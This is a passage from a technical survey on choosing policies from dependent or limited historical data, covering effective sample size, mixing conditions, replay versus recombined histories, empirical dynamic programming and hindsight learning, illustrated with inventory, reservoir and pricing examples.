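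These functions are contrived, and a shop's daily cost is unlikely to be one of them. Averages over some regular processes even converge faster than averages of independent data. *Optimal rates of uniform convergence for weighted Birkhoff averages* (2026) describes how the error can shrink like $1/N$ for movement round a circle in equal steps, but with two or more angles turning at once, special choices of step make convergence arbitrarily slow even for very smooth functions. A guaranteed rate therefore requires stronger assumptions about the source than ergodicity.

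### How many independent observations is a record worth?

The usual extra assumption is about how quickly the past loses its influence. A *first-order autoregressive* series is the simplest example. Each value's deviation from the mean is $\rho$ times the previous deviation plus a fresh random shock, so the correlation between values $k$ days apart is $\rho^k$. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would estimate the mean equally well:

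$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac kn\right)\rho^k}.$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Worth of 50 observations | Worth of 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 334 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 5.6 |

If a policy's costs on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.9, an owner who treats 50 days as independent will understate the standard error of the historical cost by a factor of almost four. Negative correlation makes the estimate more precise, and with a correlation of $-0.5$ the 50 days are worth about 146 independent ones.

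How much information a record contains also depends on what is being estimated. For the variance of a normal series with a known mean, 50 observations with $\rho=0.9$ are as informative as nearly six independent ones. This is more than for the mean, because the autocorrelation of squared deviations decays faster than that of the deviations themselves. A policy's costs can also be more persistent than the disturbances. Under an (s, S) rule, independent daily demand still produces correlated costs, since a large delivery leaves extra stock on the shelf for days.

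Mixing conditions make the same idea precise for general processes. One version, *φ-mixing*, is based on the most that knowing the past can change a forecast $l$ days ahead. The coefficient $\phi(l)$ is twice the largest possible difference between the probability of an event $l$ days from now given the past and its long-run probability, and the process is φ-mixing if $\phi(l)$ tends to zero. For the neighbourhood's booms and slumps, with switching probability $p$, the coefficient is $(1-2p)^l$. This tends to zero, but with $p$ at 1 in 10,000 the coefficients add up to about 5,000. For demand that alternates between 3 and 7, the coefficient is always 1 and the sum is infinite.

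Wang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Optimization with Dependent Data*, assume that this sum is finite and that the cost is bounded and convex in the decision. They consider one decision that applies to every observation along a single history, like the order in the one-day problem. They prove that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the expected cost of the chosen decision is at most its historical cost plus a margin. The margin depends on the largest possible cost and the sum of the mixing coefficients, and it shrinks to zero as the history gets longer. They also prove that the chosen decision converges to the best one.

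The guarantee is narrower than it looks. An autoregressive series with normal shocks fails the condition as defined, even though autoregressive series are given as an example, because the effect of a starting value can last arbitrarily long if the value is extreme enough. The margin also has no term for the complexity of the decision. That is reasonable if the cost changes gradually with the disturbance, but it cannot be right for a rule that reacts sharply to each recorded value, as a memorising policy does. The result also assumes that the cost depends only on the current disturbance, so it does not cover a shop whose stock carries over under an (s, S) rule.

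In a regression experiment with autoregressive data, Wang and colleagues found that keeping only every second or third observation to avoid dependence brought no improvement, even though they extended the history to still retain 1,000 observations. Drawing each observation from a fresh short history was worse, because those histories ended while their values still depended on their common starting point.

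### Doing well on the one history that happens

So far the aim has been a low expected cost. An investor who lives through only one market history may instead want to do well on that history. *Ergodicity, Decisions, and Partial Information* (van Handel, 2012) describes a theorem by Algoet that connects the two aims.

Each day the decision maker knows all past disturbances $X_0,\dots,X_{k-1}$, chooses $u_k$ and then pays $l(u_k,X_k)$. Let $\tilde u_k$ be the decision that minimises the expected cost given everything seen so far. Algoet's theorem is that for any other strategy $u$, with probability one,

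$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big[l(u_k,X_k)-l(\tilde u_k,X_k)\big]\ \ge 0 .$$

So no other strategy has a lower long-run average cost than $\tilde u$, except on histories that together have probability zero. Each day's cost is the sum of its expected value given the past and a surprise. The surprises have mean zero given the past, so under a mild condition on the size of the costs, their long-run average is zero, however the days depend on each other. The long-run average cost therefore depends only on the expected parts, and $\tilde u$ has the lowest expected part every day.

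The argument does not use ergodicity. In the original, non-ergodic version of the railway-station example, a strategy that conditions on past demand soon identifies the kind of neighbourhood, and Algoet's theorem applies.

The theorem also requires that the decision maker observe the whole past and that today's decision not affect tomorrow's cost. Leftover stock in a shop or stored water behind a dam violates the second condition. The theorem compares only strategies that were fixed before the history began. For any history of coin tosses, some strategy would have guessed every toss, but each such strategy has probability zero of being right forever. Choosing that strategy after seeing the tosses selects one of the theorem's probability-zero exceptions, so the theorem gives no protection against overfitting by hindsight.

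### A perfect fit that fails on half of all histories

Van Handel takes his first example of missing information from Weissman and Merhav. As with the ergodic demand that alternated between 3 and 7, a fair coin decides the first value, here 0 or 1, and the sequence then alternates forever. The decision maker must guess each value without seeing any of them, and the loss is the squared error. Always guessing one half gives a loss of 1/4 a day on every history. Guessing 1 on odd days and 0 on even days gives no loss on half the histories and a loss of 1 a day on the other half.

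Suppose an analyst obtains one complete record, replays a few blind rules on it and keeps the one with the lowest cost. One of the two alternating rules will have a historical cost of 0. Its average cost on fresh histories is 1/2, twice that of always guessing one half. The generalisation gap is therefore 1/2, however long the record.

This does not contradict the ergodic theorem, which requires the same function of the disturbances every day. An alternating rule uses one function on odd days and another on even days. If the decision maker could see yesterday's value, the rule "guess the opposite of yesterday" would be the same every day and would make no errors on any history.

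The alternating rule is overfitted by the definition used so far, because expected cost averages over fresh histories. But if tomorrow continues the recorded history, the rule will be right every day from then on, because the starting value, though set by chance, has a permanent effect. Switching to one half would then add a needless cost of 1/4 a day.

A rule tuned to one river may therefore suit that river and fail on its neighbour. But when demand is independent from day to day, a memorised rule is useless even on the next day of the same history. The test is whether the feature a policy exploits will persist where the owner means to use the policy.

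The earlier example has infinite memory, but the same problem arises in another example from van Handel, where the process is almost memoryless. In essence, a fair coin decides each day whether a light is on or off. The decision maker sees only whether the light changed, never whether it is on. Knowing the first day's state would be enough to work out every later one by counting changes. So the strategy "assume it started off, then count" is perfect on half the histories and always wrong on the other half. Observations two days apart are independent, which is about as much mixing as one can ask for, but the strategy's running count always depends on its first guess. The shop that orders exactly five units every day has the same defect.

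For problems with finitely many possible decisions, van Handel proves that minimising the expected cost gives the best long-run result on almost every history if the hidden process forgets its distant past even when all the observations are known. The light fails this condition because the changes and the first state together determine every later state.

### Choosing a policy for the next period

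The question of which future counts also arises in economics, where a central bank or government typically has one national time series. Kitagawa, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Policy Choice in Time Series by Empirical Welfare Maximization*, build the answer into the planner's objective. In each period the planner chooses between two actions, such as a high or a low interest rate, and then observes an outcome. *Conditional welfare* is the expected outcome next period given the history that occurred. *Unconditional welfare* averages this over all the histories that might have occurred. In the alternating example, the rule that fits the record has higher conditional welfare, while guessing one half has higher unconditional welfare.

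Unlike a small shop's orders, the planner's past actions influenced the recorded outcomes, so replay is impossible. Kitagawa and colleagues weight each outcome by the inverse of the probability that the planner would take the action that was taken. If a government in some situation relaxed its rules one time in five, each relaxation in that situation counts five times. The method then picks the policy with the highest weighted average outcome. For conditional welfare, it averages only over past periods that resemble the present one.

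The simplest version of the theory makes these assumptions:

- Only the current and the previous action affect an outcome, and given the previous action, the more distant past has no bearing on what happens next.
- Each action always had a probability above some minimum.
- Given the observed history, the choice of action was as good as random.
- Outcomes are bounded.
- The ordering of policies carries over from past to future. Formally, for some constant $c$ and every policy $g$,

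$$V_T(g^*)-V_T(g)\le c\,\big[\bar V(g^*)-\bar V(g)\big],$$

where $V_T$ is welfare next period, $\bar V$ is its average over comparable past periods, and $g^*$ is the best policy for next period.

The last assumption replaces stationarity and is weaker. Output may follow a trend, even a random one, because the trend affects both policies equally and cancels out of the differences. The effect of the action may also vary. If it has always been between 1 and 4, the assumption holds with $c=4$. But if an action that used to help has begun to do harm, the assumption fails for every $c$.

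The expected loss compared with the best policy is then at most $2cC/\sqrt{T-1}$, where $C$ is a constant. This is because next period's loss is at most $c$ times the average loss the chosen policy would have had in the past, which is at most twice the largest error in the weighted averages. Each period's error has mean zero given the past, like the surprises in Algoet's theorem, so the errors in the weighted averages shrink at the usual square-root rate without any mixing condition.

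A guarantee for unconditional welfare also requires the planner to know that the observed history is representative of those that might have occurred, and the bound gains a term that grows with the strength of the dependence over time. Conditional welfare is harder to estimate when a continuous variable describes the situation, because no past period matches the present exactly. Averaging over similar periods gives a loss of order $T^{-2/5}$, so halving the bound takes 5.7 times the data, compared with four times at the square-root rate. Kitagawa and colleagues recover the square-root rate by optimising unconditional welfare, provided that the policy class contains a policy that is best in every situation and the present situation is not too exceptional.

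They apply their method to Covid-19 restrictions in the United States, using 92 weekly observations from April 2020 to January 2022. The action is either to relax restrictions or to maintain or tighten them, and the outcome is deaths two weeks later. They estimated the probability of each action from cases, deaths, recent changes in both, the current strictness of the rules, vaccination and the state of the economy. They searched policies that set a threshold for each of a few variables. The best two-variable rule was to maintain or tighten restrictions if weekly deaths had fallen by less than 745 and the strictness index was below 62.6. When they added vaccination and the change in cases, the first threshold moved to 1,007.5 and the second stayed at 62.6. They take this as a sign that the rule is robust.

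This is weak evidence that the rule would work. The thresholds came from the same 92 weeks each time, and those weeks contain only about five waves of infection, so the effective sample is much smaller than 92. The rule itself is also suspect. The objective counts only deaths, and the policy class includes never relaxing restrictions. Since the search selected a rule that relaxes them in some situations, the weighted record must show fewer deaths there after relaxing than after not relaxing. It is hard to see how lifting restrictions would itself save lives within two weeks, so chance or unrecorded differences between the weeks probably helped to shape the rule. Kitagawa and colleagues note that none of the series looks stationary, and vaccines and new variants could well have changed the effect of restrictions during the sample.

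### When the source changes

If the data source changes over time, the long-run expected cost may not exist. The historical cost then estimates an average over past conditions, and a longer record only makes that estimate more precise.

Suppose a shop starts each day with no stock and pays the square of the difference between its order and demand. Daily demand has a standard deviation of 3 around a mean that takes a random step each day, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over a year, the mean typically moves by about 1.9 units. If the owner orders the average of the last $n$ demands, daily noise contributes $9/n$ to the excess cost and drift contributes roughly $0.01\,n/3$.

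| Days in the average | Excess cost from noise | Excess cost from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 365 | 0.02 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 3.34 | 3.35 |

The best window is about $\sqrt3$ times the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 52 days, so an owner with three years of data does better to ignore nearly all of it. If the noise around the mean has a day-to-day correlation of 0.5, the variance it adds to the estimate roughly triples and the best window grows to about 90 days. A policy with more parameters also needs a longer window, so it must learn from older data.

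If the mean suddenly jumps by one unit, an owner who relies on a long record from before the jump has an extra loss of 1 a day, while one who averages only the days since the jump has an extra loss of $9/k$ after $k$ days. The new data give the smaller loss after nine days. For a jump of 0.3 units, this takes a hundred days.

The same trade-off can matter when the source is ergodic. In the neighbourhood with 27-year booms and slumps, an infinitely long record would lead the owner to the best constant order, 5.5, which is 2.5 units off in booms and slumps alike and costs an extra 6.25 a day. Ordering the average of the last month's demand would be far better almost all the time. With a single record, the owner may be unable to tell a slow cycle from a permanent change, but recent data are the better guide in either case.

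The owner can also give older periods less weight instead of cutting them off. Kitagawa and colleagues allow for such weights in their method, to reflect the planner's beliefs about which past periods are most informative, but leave how to choose them to later work. The owner doesn't know the size of the drift, so in practice they must also use the record to choose the window or the weights, for example by testing them on later blocks of time.

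Sometimes the policy itself causes the change. According to the Lucas critique, people adjust their behaviour when they learn that the government follows a new rule, so relationships estimated under the old rule may no longer hold. In a standard model of inflation and output, Kitagawa and colleagues distinguish a one-off choice of interest rate, which leaves expectations about the rule unchanged, from a change in the rule. Their method can compare rules if the record covers periods under several of them and people understood at the time which one was in force. Even a long record does not meet this condition if the country has only ever had one rule.

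## Should past data be replayed whole or turned into a model first?

Suppose a shop sells a seasonal product for five days each year and has twenty years of demand data. To choose a policy, the owner can replay the twenty histories as they happened, or fit a model of demand to them and look for the policy that does best under the model. Replay preserves how demand on one day relates to demand on the next, but there are only twenty histories. A model can generate as many histories as the owner wants, but they all share the model's mistakes.

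### Recombining the days

The simplest model assumes that demand is independent from day to day, although each day may have its own distribution. Then the first day of one history could just as well have come before the second day of another. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with two histories of three days, 1, 3, 5 and 2, 4, 6. Either first day can go with either second day and either third day, which gives eight histories instead of two. In general, $N$ histories of $T$ days give $N^T$ recombined ones, so the shop's twenty histories of five days become 3.2 million.

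The owner can find the best policy for all of them without replaying any, by *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the last day. For each possible stock on the last morning, the owner finds the order with the lowest average cost over the twenty demands recorded for that day. That lowest cost is the *value* of the stock. On the day before, an order costs whatever it costs that day plus the value of the stock it leaves for the next morning, and the calculation continues back to day one:

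$$V_t(x)=\min_{q\ge0}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[c_t(x,q,d_{i,t})+V_{t+1}(x+q-d_{i,t})\Big],\qquad V_{T+1}=0 .$$

Each combination of stock and order needs only twenty calculations a day.

Recombination helps most with events that are individually common but rarely occur together. Suppose each day independently has a 20% chance of being busy. Three given days are all busy in only 0.8% of years, so 85% of twenty-year records contain no such year, and replaying those records gives it zero probability. But about 97% of records contain at least one busy example of each of the three days, which recombination can put together in one year.

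It also removes the false foresight that a rich policy class can gain from replay. The same twenty demands are possible on the third day whatever happened on the first two, so a policy can't use past demand to predict future demand. The owner can therefore search all policies instead of a small class, but the estimated cost of the best one is still too low on average.

Xie and colleagues prove that their guarantees for replay also hold for recombined histories if the days are independent. In their example, the eight histories split into four pairs: 135 with 246, 136 with 245, 145 with 236, and 146 with 235. Each pair uses every recorded demand exactly once, so it is statistically equivalent to the original record. A policy's gap on all eight histories is the average of its gaps on the four pairs, so the largest gap in the policy class cannot exceed the average of the four pairs' largest gaps.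 The expected largest gap is therefore no bigger than under replay.

### When the days are not independent

A market stall opens for two days and must bring all its stock on the first morning. Each leftover unit costs 1 and each missed sale costs 9. In half of all years, demand is 8 units on the first day and 2 on the second, and in the other half it is 2 and then 8, perhaps because the same customers come on whichever day is sunnier. Total demand is always 10, so an owner who chooses the stock by replaying past years brings 10 units and has no leftovers or missed sales.

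Recombination adds years with demands of 8 and 8 or 2 and 2, which never happen. The total then appears to be 4, 10 or 16 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. With shortages this expensive, the owner brings 16 units and has 6 left over every year. More data will not correct this error. If the demands on the two days had instead been 8 and 8 or 2 and 2, the owner would have brought 16 units under either method, so a false assumption of independence doesn't always lead to a worse decision.

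Xie and colleagues compared the two methods in simulation, with immediate delivery, no delivery charge and shortages nine times as expensive as leftovers. Both methods produced a policy with one order-up-to level for each day. In the first test, demand was independent, with a different mean and spread each day. They used horizons of two and five days and records of 4 to 36 histories, and averaged the results over ten demand patterns with 100 simulated records each. For the five-day horizon, they reduced demand to between 0 and 4 units so they could find the exact best levels by brute force.

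Recombination performed best at every record size. Its advantage was larger with five days than with two, but even with five days, replay cost less than 2% more once there were 12 histories. With about 32 histories, the methods performed almost the same.

In the second test, Xie and colleagues drew 5 or 20 demand histories from a correlated normal distribution and treated them as the only ones that could occur, each equally likely. Both methods were given all of these histories, which is the same as having unlimited data. Replay did better at most levels of correlation, and its lead grew as the horizon lengthened and as the correlation approached −1.

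In this second test, the record contains every possible history, so replay finds the best list of levels for the true distribution and recombination can at most match it. The test therefore shows how much is lost by wrongly assuming independence, but not how replay compares when demand is correlated and the record is short. Using only 5 or 20 possible histories also makes the dependence very strong. Xie and colleagues conclude that replay is preferable with a moderate number of histories, because it loses little if demand is independent and gains more if it is not. This is sensible for a shop with a dozen or more histories and few levels to choose. With four histories, the choice depends on how strongly the owner believes the days are linked.

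### Two estimates of the same long-run cost

The two approaches make different errors even when the assumption of independence is correct. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chen, Isik and Milz, 2026) compares them on problems that never end, with disturbances drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A cost $t$ periods from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is below 1. The aim is to estimate $V(x)$, the lowest expected discounted cost from state $x$.

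*Empirical dynamic programming* takes $N$ recorded disturbances and solves the equation above with their average in place of the true expectation. Because the horizon is infinite, the same value function $\hat V_N$ appears on both sides. Chen and colleagues prove that the scaled error $\sqrt N(\hat V_N-V)$ approaches a normally distributed function $G$ with mean zero that satisfies

$$G(x)=H(x)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[G(x')\big],$$

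where $x'$ is the next state under the best policy. $H(x)$ is the error from averaging over the sample for a single period, as if the value of tomorrow's state were already known. The total error is therefore this period's error plus the discounted error inherited from the next state.

The *trajectory-based* method takes $N$ independent histories of unlimited length and picks the policy with the lowest average discounted cost from a class that contains the best policy. Its scaled error also approaches a normal distribution as $N$ grows, with the same variance as one history's total discounted cost under the best policy.

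Both results require the best decision to be essentially unique. If several decisions tie, the limiting distribution for dynamic programming involves the minimum of several random errors and need not be normal. Similarly, the tied positions in the bet on a price gave an error that was always in the same direction.

For a shop with no delivery charge and an opening stock no higher than the best order-up-to level, the trajectory method's variance is $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$ times that of dynamic programming. To see why, suppose each day adds an independent cost with variance $v$. Each day of a history has a fresh demand, so high and low costs partly cancel, and the variance of the discounted sum is $v(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots)=v/(1-\gamma^2)$. Dynamic programming uses the same $N$ demands to represent every future day. If they happen to be unusually costly, every future day looks too costly,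 and the errors add up to a variance of $v/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this is 19 times the trajectory method's variance.

But $N$ counts single demands in dynamic programming and entire infinite histories in replay. Suppose a shop with $\gamma=0.9$ has 4,400 recorded demands. For replay, it could cut them into 100 histories of 44 days, just long enough to include 99% of the discounted cost, and the variance would be about $5.26v/100=0.053v$. Dynamic programming can use all 4,400 demands at once, with a variance of $100v/4{,}400=0.023v$, so its standard error is about a third smaller.

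Reusing the same disturbances can also make errors cancel. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the system alternates between two states after the first step, and a disturbance that raises the cost in one state lowers it by the same amount in the other. With $\gamma=0.9$, the variance is 1.2 for dynamic programming and 5.3 for the trajectory method, even though the trajectory method uses whole histories. If the disturbance instead pushes both costs in the same direction, twice as strongly in one state as in the other, the variance is 705 for dynamic programming and 41 for the trajectory method.

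These theorems describe errors in the estimated cost of the best policy, so they help an owner judge a cost forecast. Chen and colleagues do not study how much the resulting policies would cost on new data.

### Planning on the average forecast

*Model predictive control* is simpler still. At each step, the planner observes the current situation, assumes that all future disturbances will equal their forecasts, solves the resulting deterministic problem, and carries out only the first decision before planning again at the next step. In the simplest version, the forecast is the average of the recorded disturbances, which is all the planner uses from the record.

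For some problems with squared costs, planning on the mean demand loses nothing. The best policy in the production example was to make $Z_1+10$ units, which depends on the second demand only through its mean. In the one-day ordering problem, however, planning on the mean gives an order of 0.5 with an expected cost of 1.25, while the order chosen from ten past demands has an average cost of 0.545.

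In *On the Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Dynamic Programming and Model Predictive Control*, Keehan, Philpott and Anderson ask when planning with the average forecast does better than dynamic programming on a small sample. They first consider where the randomness enters the problem.

If prices are random, each plan's cost is typically a straight-line function of the price. A planner who sees the price can choose the cheapest plan, so the planner's cost is the lowest of several straight lines, which is a concave function of the price. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most its value at the mean. Among all price distributions with a given mean, expected cost is therefore highest when the price always equals the mean, so planning on the mean is a form of robust optimisation.

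If the randomness affects what is feasible, the cost tends to be convex, and assuming the mean gives the lowest expected cost of any distribution with that mean. Suppose a hydropower plant needs 10 units of water a month, receives 5 or 15 with equal probability and cannot store any. It has to buy replacement power for the missing 5 units in half of all months, but a planner who assumes an inflow of 10 expects to buy none. Keehan and colleagues prove that, when the planner knows the true mean, a policy based on it costs no more than predicted if the cost is concave and no less than predicted if it is convex.

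This does not settle which policy is better, so they studied a merchant who owns a stock of goods and decides each period how much to sell at the current price $p$. Prices are independent from period to period. Keeping $y$ units costs $y^2/2$ per period, and the discount factor is $\beta=0.99$. With recorded prices $p_1,\dots,p_N$, the merchant who uses dynamic programming sells until the remaining stock is

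$$y=\beta\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max(p_i-p,0)-(1-\beta)p ,$$

or sells everything if this is negative, and sells nothing if it exceeds the current stock. The merchant who plans on the mean replaces the average with $\max(\bar p-p,0)$, where $\bar p$ is the average recorded price.

Suppose the recorded prices are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, and the current price is 1. The first merchant treats each recorded price as equally likely and keeps 0.36 units in the hope of another 2.5. The second expects the average price, 1, from now on and sells everything. If 2.5 was a fluke, the first merchant will pay for storage for a long time while waiting for a price that hardly ever comes. This is overfitting, because the first merchant gives a rare price a probability of one in four. Using the average as the forecast avoids some of it.

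Keehan and colleagues simulated both policies 100,000 times for each sample size, under five price distributions with a mean of 1.

| Distribution of prices | Sample sizes at which the average forecast earned more |
|---|---|
| Triangular, with a longer tail of low prices | None |
| Triangular, with a longer tail of high prices | Up to 4 |
| The same, with four times the variance | Up to 4, by a wider margin |
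| Exponential | Up to 10 |
| Lognormal | Up to 50 |

With only two lognormal prices on record, dynamic programming still did better for typical samples, but it did worse on average because occasional samples contained a very high price. For exponential prices and any fixed sample size of at least two, its expected result provably becomes arbitrarily bad as the discount factor approaches 1, while that of planning on the mean stays bounded.

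More data corrects the first merchant's mistake, but the second merchant would ignore the spread of prices even with a perfect record. The results also come from a problem in which the merchant can only sell. So the average forecast is worth trying when records are short and the main uncertainty is a price that occasionally jumps. It is a poor choice for a dam or a shop that must guard against shortages.

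### Synthetic histories

A planner can also replay policies on artificial histories. The *bootstrap* creates these by drawing at random from the record, with replacement. Drawing whole histories adds no information about which policy is best, because over many draws every history appears equally often and each policy's average cost approaches its average on the original record. The draws are more useful for estimating how much the chosen policy would vary from one record to another, or for bagging, which averages the policies chosen on different draws.

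Drawing single days from different years adds recombined histories, sampled from the $N^T$ possible ones, but it relies on the same assumption of independence.

With one long history, planners often draw blocks of consecutive days. This preserves the dependence between days within a block but not between blocks. If a quarter of all months are dry and the planner draws one-month blocks, the probability of drawing twelve dry months in a row is about one in 17 million, even if the real river has a year-long drought every few decades. Longer blocks preserve longer droughts, but there are fewer of them to recombine.

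A bootstrap cannot produce a daily inflow larger than the largest on record, and a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year is missing from about 60% of fifty-year records. A generator based on a fitted distribution can produce larger floods, but their size and frequency depend on the distribution the planner chose.

Generating more histories from a fitted model reduces the error from having too few synthetic histories, but not the error in the model itself. Take again the shop that pays the square of its ordering error, with a standard deviation of 3 in daily demand. If mean demand is fixed and the owner estimates it from 36 days, the excess cost averages $9/36=0.25$ a day, and simulating more histories doesn't reduce it. Simulation stops a large neural network from memorising individual histories, as Reppen, Soner and Tissot-Daguette pointed out, but the network then learns the best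 policy for the fitted model.

The model has to include dependence over time to generate realistic histories. Silva, Valladão and Homem-de-Mello use a *hidden Markov model* of asset returns in *A Data-Driven Approach for a Class of Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Problems*. The model assumes the market is always in one of a few states that nobody observes directly, such as rising, falling or neither. Each state has its own distribution of returns, and the market moves between states with fixed probabilities. An algorithm fits the model by alternately estimating how likely each state was on each past date and updating the return distributions and transition probabilities to fit those estimates.

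With a single state, this model would treat returns as independent draws from one distribution. More states capture more dependence but leave fewer observations to estimate each one. Silva and colleagues warn that a policy based on the estimated transition probabilities can overfit, so they let those probabilities vary within limits. The estimates can be imprecise even with a long history. If each state lasts two years on average, twenty years of daily returns contain about 5,000 observations but only about ten switches between states, so the estimated switching rate will typically be wrong by about a third.

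### Choosing which scenarios to train on

When the climate is changing, even a perfect model of the past may be a poor guide to the future, so water planners often train policies on climate projections instead. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness of reservoir operating policies*, studied three large reservoirs in northern California using 97 projections of daily river flow, snow and weather from 31 climate models. They preferred these to synthetic generators partly because the projections keep precipitation, temperature, snowpack and streamflow consistent across several river basins, which is hard to do with generators.

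A policy consisted of 34 settings for forecasts, flood storage and cuts in releases. The objectives were flood control, stored water at the end of the year, flow through the river delta, water exports and hydropower. For each scenario, Cohen and colleagues measured the *baseline regret*, which is how far the current rules fell short of the best settings for that scenario alone. They then sorted the scenarios for 2070–2100 into a high-regret group, a wet low-regret group and a dry low-regret group. They put about half of each group into a training set and tested the resulting policies on the rest.

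Training on the 13 high-regret scenarios did no worse than training on all 50, according to statistical tests over the 47 test scenarios, and it took 9,733 hours of computing, including the calculation of regret, instead of 24,500. It also did better than training on the 37 low-regret scenarios, although those covered a similar range of streamflow and snowpack. For the wet test scenarios, the best training set combined the high-regret and wet groups, and policies trained without any wet scenarios did poorly.

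The number of histories in a training set is therefore a poor measure of how much the search can learn from it. When the current rules already handle a scenario well, most sensible changes make little difference, so the scenario adds little information. However, with 47 test scenarios, failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Some training and test scenarios came from the same climate model, so the test was easier than a truly new future would be. Cohen and colleagues also counted only policies that beat the current rules in every test scenario, so the test data helped to select the policies and probably made them all look better than they are. Choosing scenarios by regret also changes the objective, because the training average no longer estimates the expected cost over all futures.

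### Learning from hindsight

The regret calculation uses full knowledge of each scenario to decide which scenarios matter. *Hindsight learning*, which Sinclair and colleagues developed, uses full knowledge of each past history to judge individual decisions. The planner considers each action available in a given state and asks how much reward it would have led to if all later decisions had been made with perfect foresight. The planner averages the answers over the recorded histories and picks the action with the highest average. In symbols, the hindsight value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

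$$Q^\dagger(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[\text{reward now}+\text{best later reward, knowing the future}\big].$$

Hindsight learning averages the consequences of each action rather than copying a clairvoyant's decisions, which went wrong in the ordering problem with the irrelevant temperature. It also removes much of the noise, because it compares actions on the same recorded future and assumes the best possible decisions afterwards.

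The price is *hindsight bias*. Suppose a player can take 6 now, or wait and then bet on a coin toss, winning 10 for a correct guess. Waiting is worth 5. But someone who knew the toss would always guess correctly, so the hindsight value of waiting is 10, and the method chooses to wait. The bias is the amount by which hindsight overrates the chosen action, minus the amount by which it overrates the truly best one:

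$$\Delta(s)=\big[Q^\dagger(s,a^\dagger)-Q^*(s,a^\dagger)\big]-\big[Q^\dagger(s,a^*)-Q^*(s,a^*)\big].$$

Here $a^\dagger$ is the action with the highest hindsight value, $a^*$ is the best action and $Q^*$ is the true value. In the example the bias is $(10-5)-(6-6)=5$, and the player loses 1 by waiting. Sinclair and colleagues prove that the total expected loss is at most the sum of the biases in the states the policy visits. If the hindsight value exceeds the true value by the same amount for every action, the bias is zero and the choice is still correct. This is the case in the one-day ordering problem, where no decision remains after the order for foresight to improve.

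The loss can be large. A player who repeats the coin game $T$ times loses $T$ in total, and Sinclair and colleagues show that in some problems the loss grows in proportion to the horizon. Unlike the estimation error of replay, this loss remains however much data is available. They also show that for other problems, including packing randomly arriving items into bins, the total loss stays below a constant however long the horizon. Hindsight learning therefore suits problems where later decisions can adapt to events with little loss, and is dangerous where today's choice should protect against events the planner cannot foresee.

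Solving a planning problem for every action in real time can take too long, so Sinclair and colleagues trained policies to imitate the hindsight choices. Training runs the current policy on a recorded history, computes the hindsight value of each action in the states it reaches, and adjusts the policy towards actions with higher values. They compared this with reinforcement learning, which evaluates a decision by the reward that followed when the learner tried it.

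In a hiring problem, a manager sees candidates one at a time and can accept three out of every five. Trained on a single recorded sequence, hindsight learning fell 2.4% short of the optimum with five candidates, and reinforcement learning fell 24.8% short. With 100 candidates, the shortfalls were 2.6% and 3.7% respectively. In an airline booking problem with 100 requests and 100 recorded sequences, they were 13.3% and 16.5%. A policy that used the hindsight values directly fell 4.5% short in the airline problem, so most of hindsight learning's shortfall came from imperfect imitation rather than hindsight bias.

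They then tested the methods on placing virtual machines on 80 physical servers while keeping as few servers active as possible, using request data from a public cloud. Compared with a standard rule that picks the server with the least spare room, the two versions of hindsight learning saved 4.33 and 3.71 servers on average, and the reinforcement learning methods saved none. Full foresight would have saved 4.96, so hindsight bias and all other errors together reduced the better version's saving by about 0.6 servers. In simulations of five real clusters over 44 days, hindsight learning saved between 0.02 and 3.20 servers per cluster compared with the rule in use, and the saving was statistically significant in three of them.

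Hindsight learning does not by itself prevent a policy from memorising the historical data. The averaging works only if several histories pass through states that the policy treats alike. The cloud policy scored each server from a limited set of features, which forced it to treat many moments alike. A network that could tell all the histories apart would average each hindsight value over a single history, so the highest-valued action would be the one a planner who knew that history's future would choose.

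## Which limits on the policy help when data are scarce?

The simplest way to keep a policy from memorising individual moments is to choose it from a small class, which forces it to treat many moments alike. This lowers the estimation error but may raise the approximation error. More data reduce only the estimation error, so a small class tends to perform better on a short record and a large one on a long record.

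### One order or five

Suppose a shop opens five days a week and starts each day with no stock. Its daily cost is the square of the difference between its order and that day's demand. Demand has a standard deviation of 3 around a mean that depends on the day of the week, and the five means have a variance of 1. The owner has $N$ weeks of data.

If the owner orders the average of all demands every day, the excess cost is $1+1.8/N$. The 1 is approximation error, and the $1.8/N$ comes from estimating the average from $5N$ demands. If the owner orders a separate average for each day, there is no approximation error, but each average uses only $N$ demands, so the excess cost is $9/N$.

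| Weeks of data | One order for all days | A separate order for each day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 0.45 |

The two are equal at 7.2 weeks. In general, with $T$ days, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and variance $v$ between the daily means, the crossing point is

$$N^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{v}\Big(1-\frac1T\Big).$$

Noisier demand moves the crossing to a longer record, and larger differences between days move it to a shorter one.

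### Crossing points for inventory rules

Xie and colleagues looked for such crossing points with standard inventory rules and records of 2 to 20 histories. Deliveries arrived immediately, and shortages cost nine times as much as leftovers. They averaged the results over ten sets of demand parameters, with 100 simulated records for each.

In the first comparison, each delivery carried a fixed charge $K$, and demand was independent from day to day with an unchanging distribution. An (s, S) rule is close to optimal here if the horizon is long. Its rival had the same form but took the distance between $s$ and $S$ from a formula,

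$$S-s=\sqrt{\frac{2K\bar\mu(h+b)}{hb}},$$

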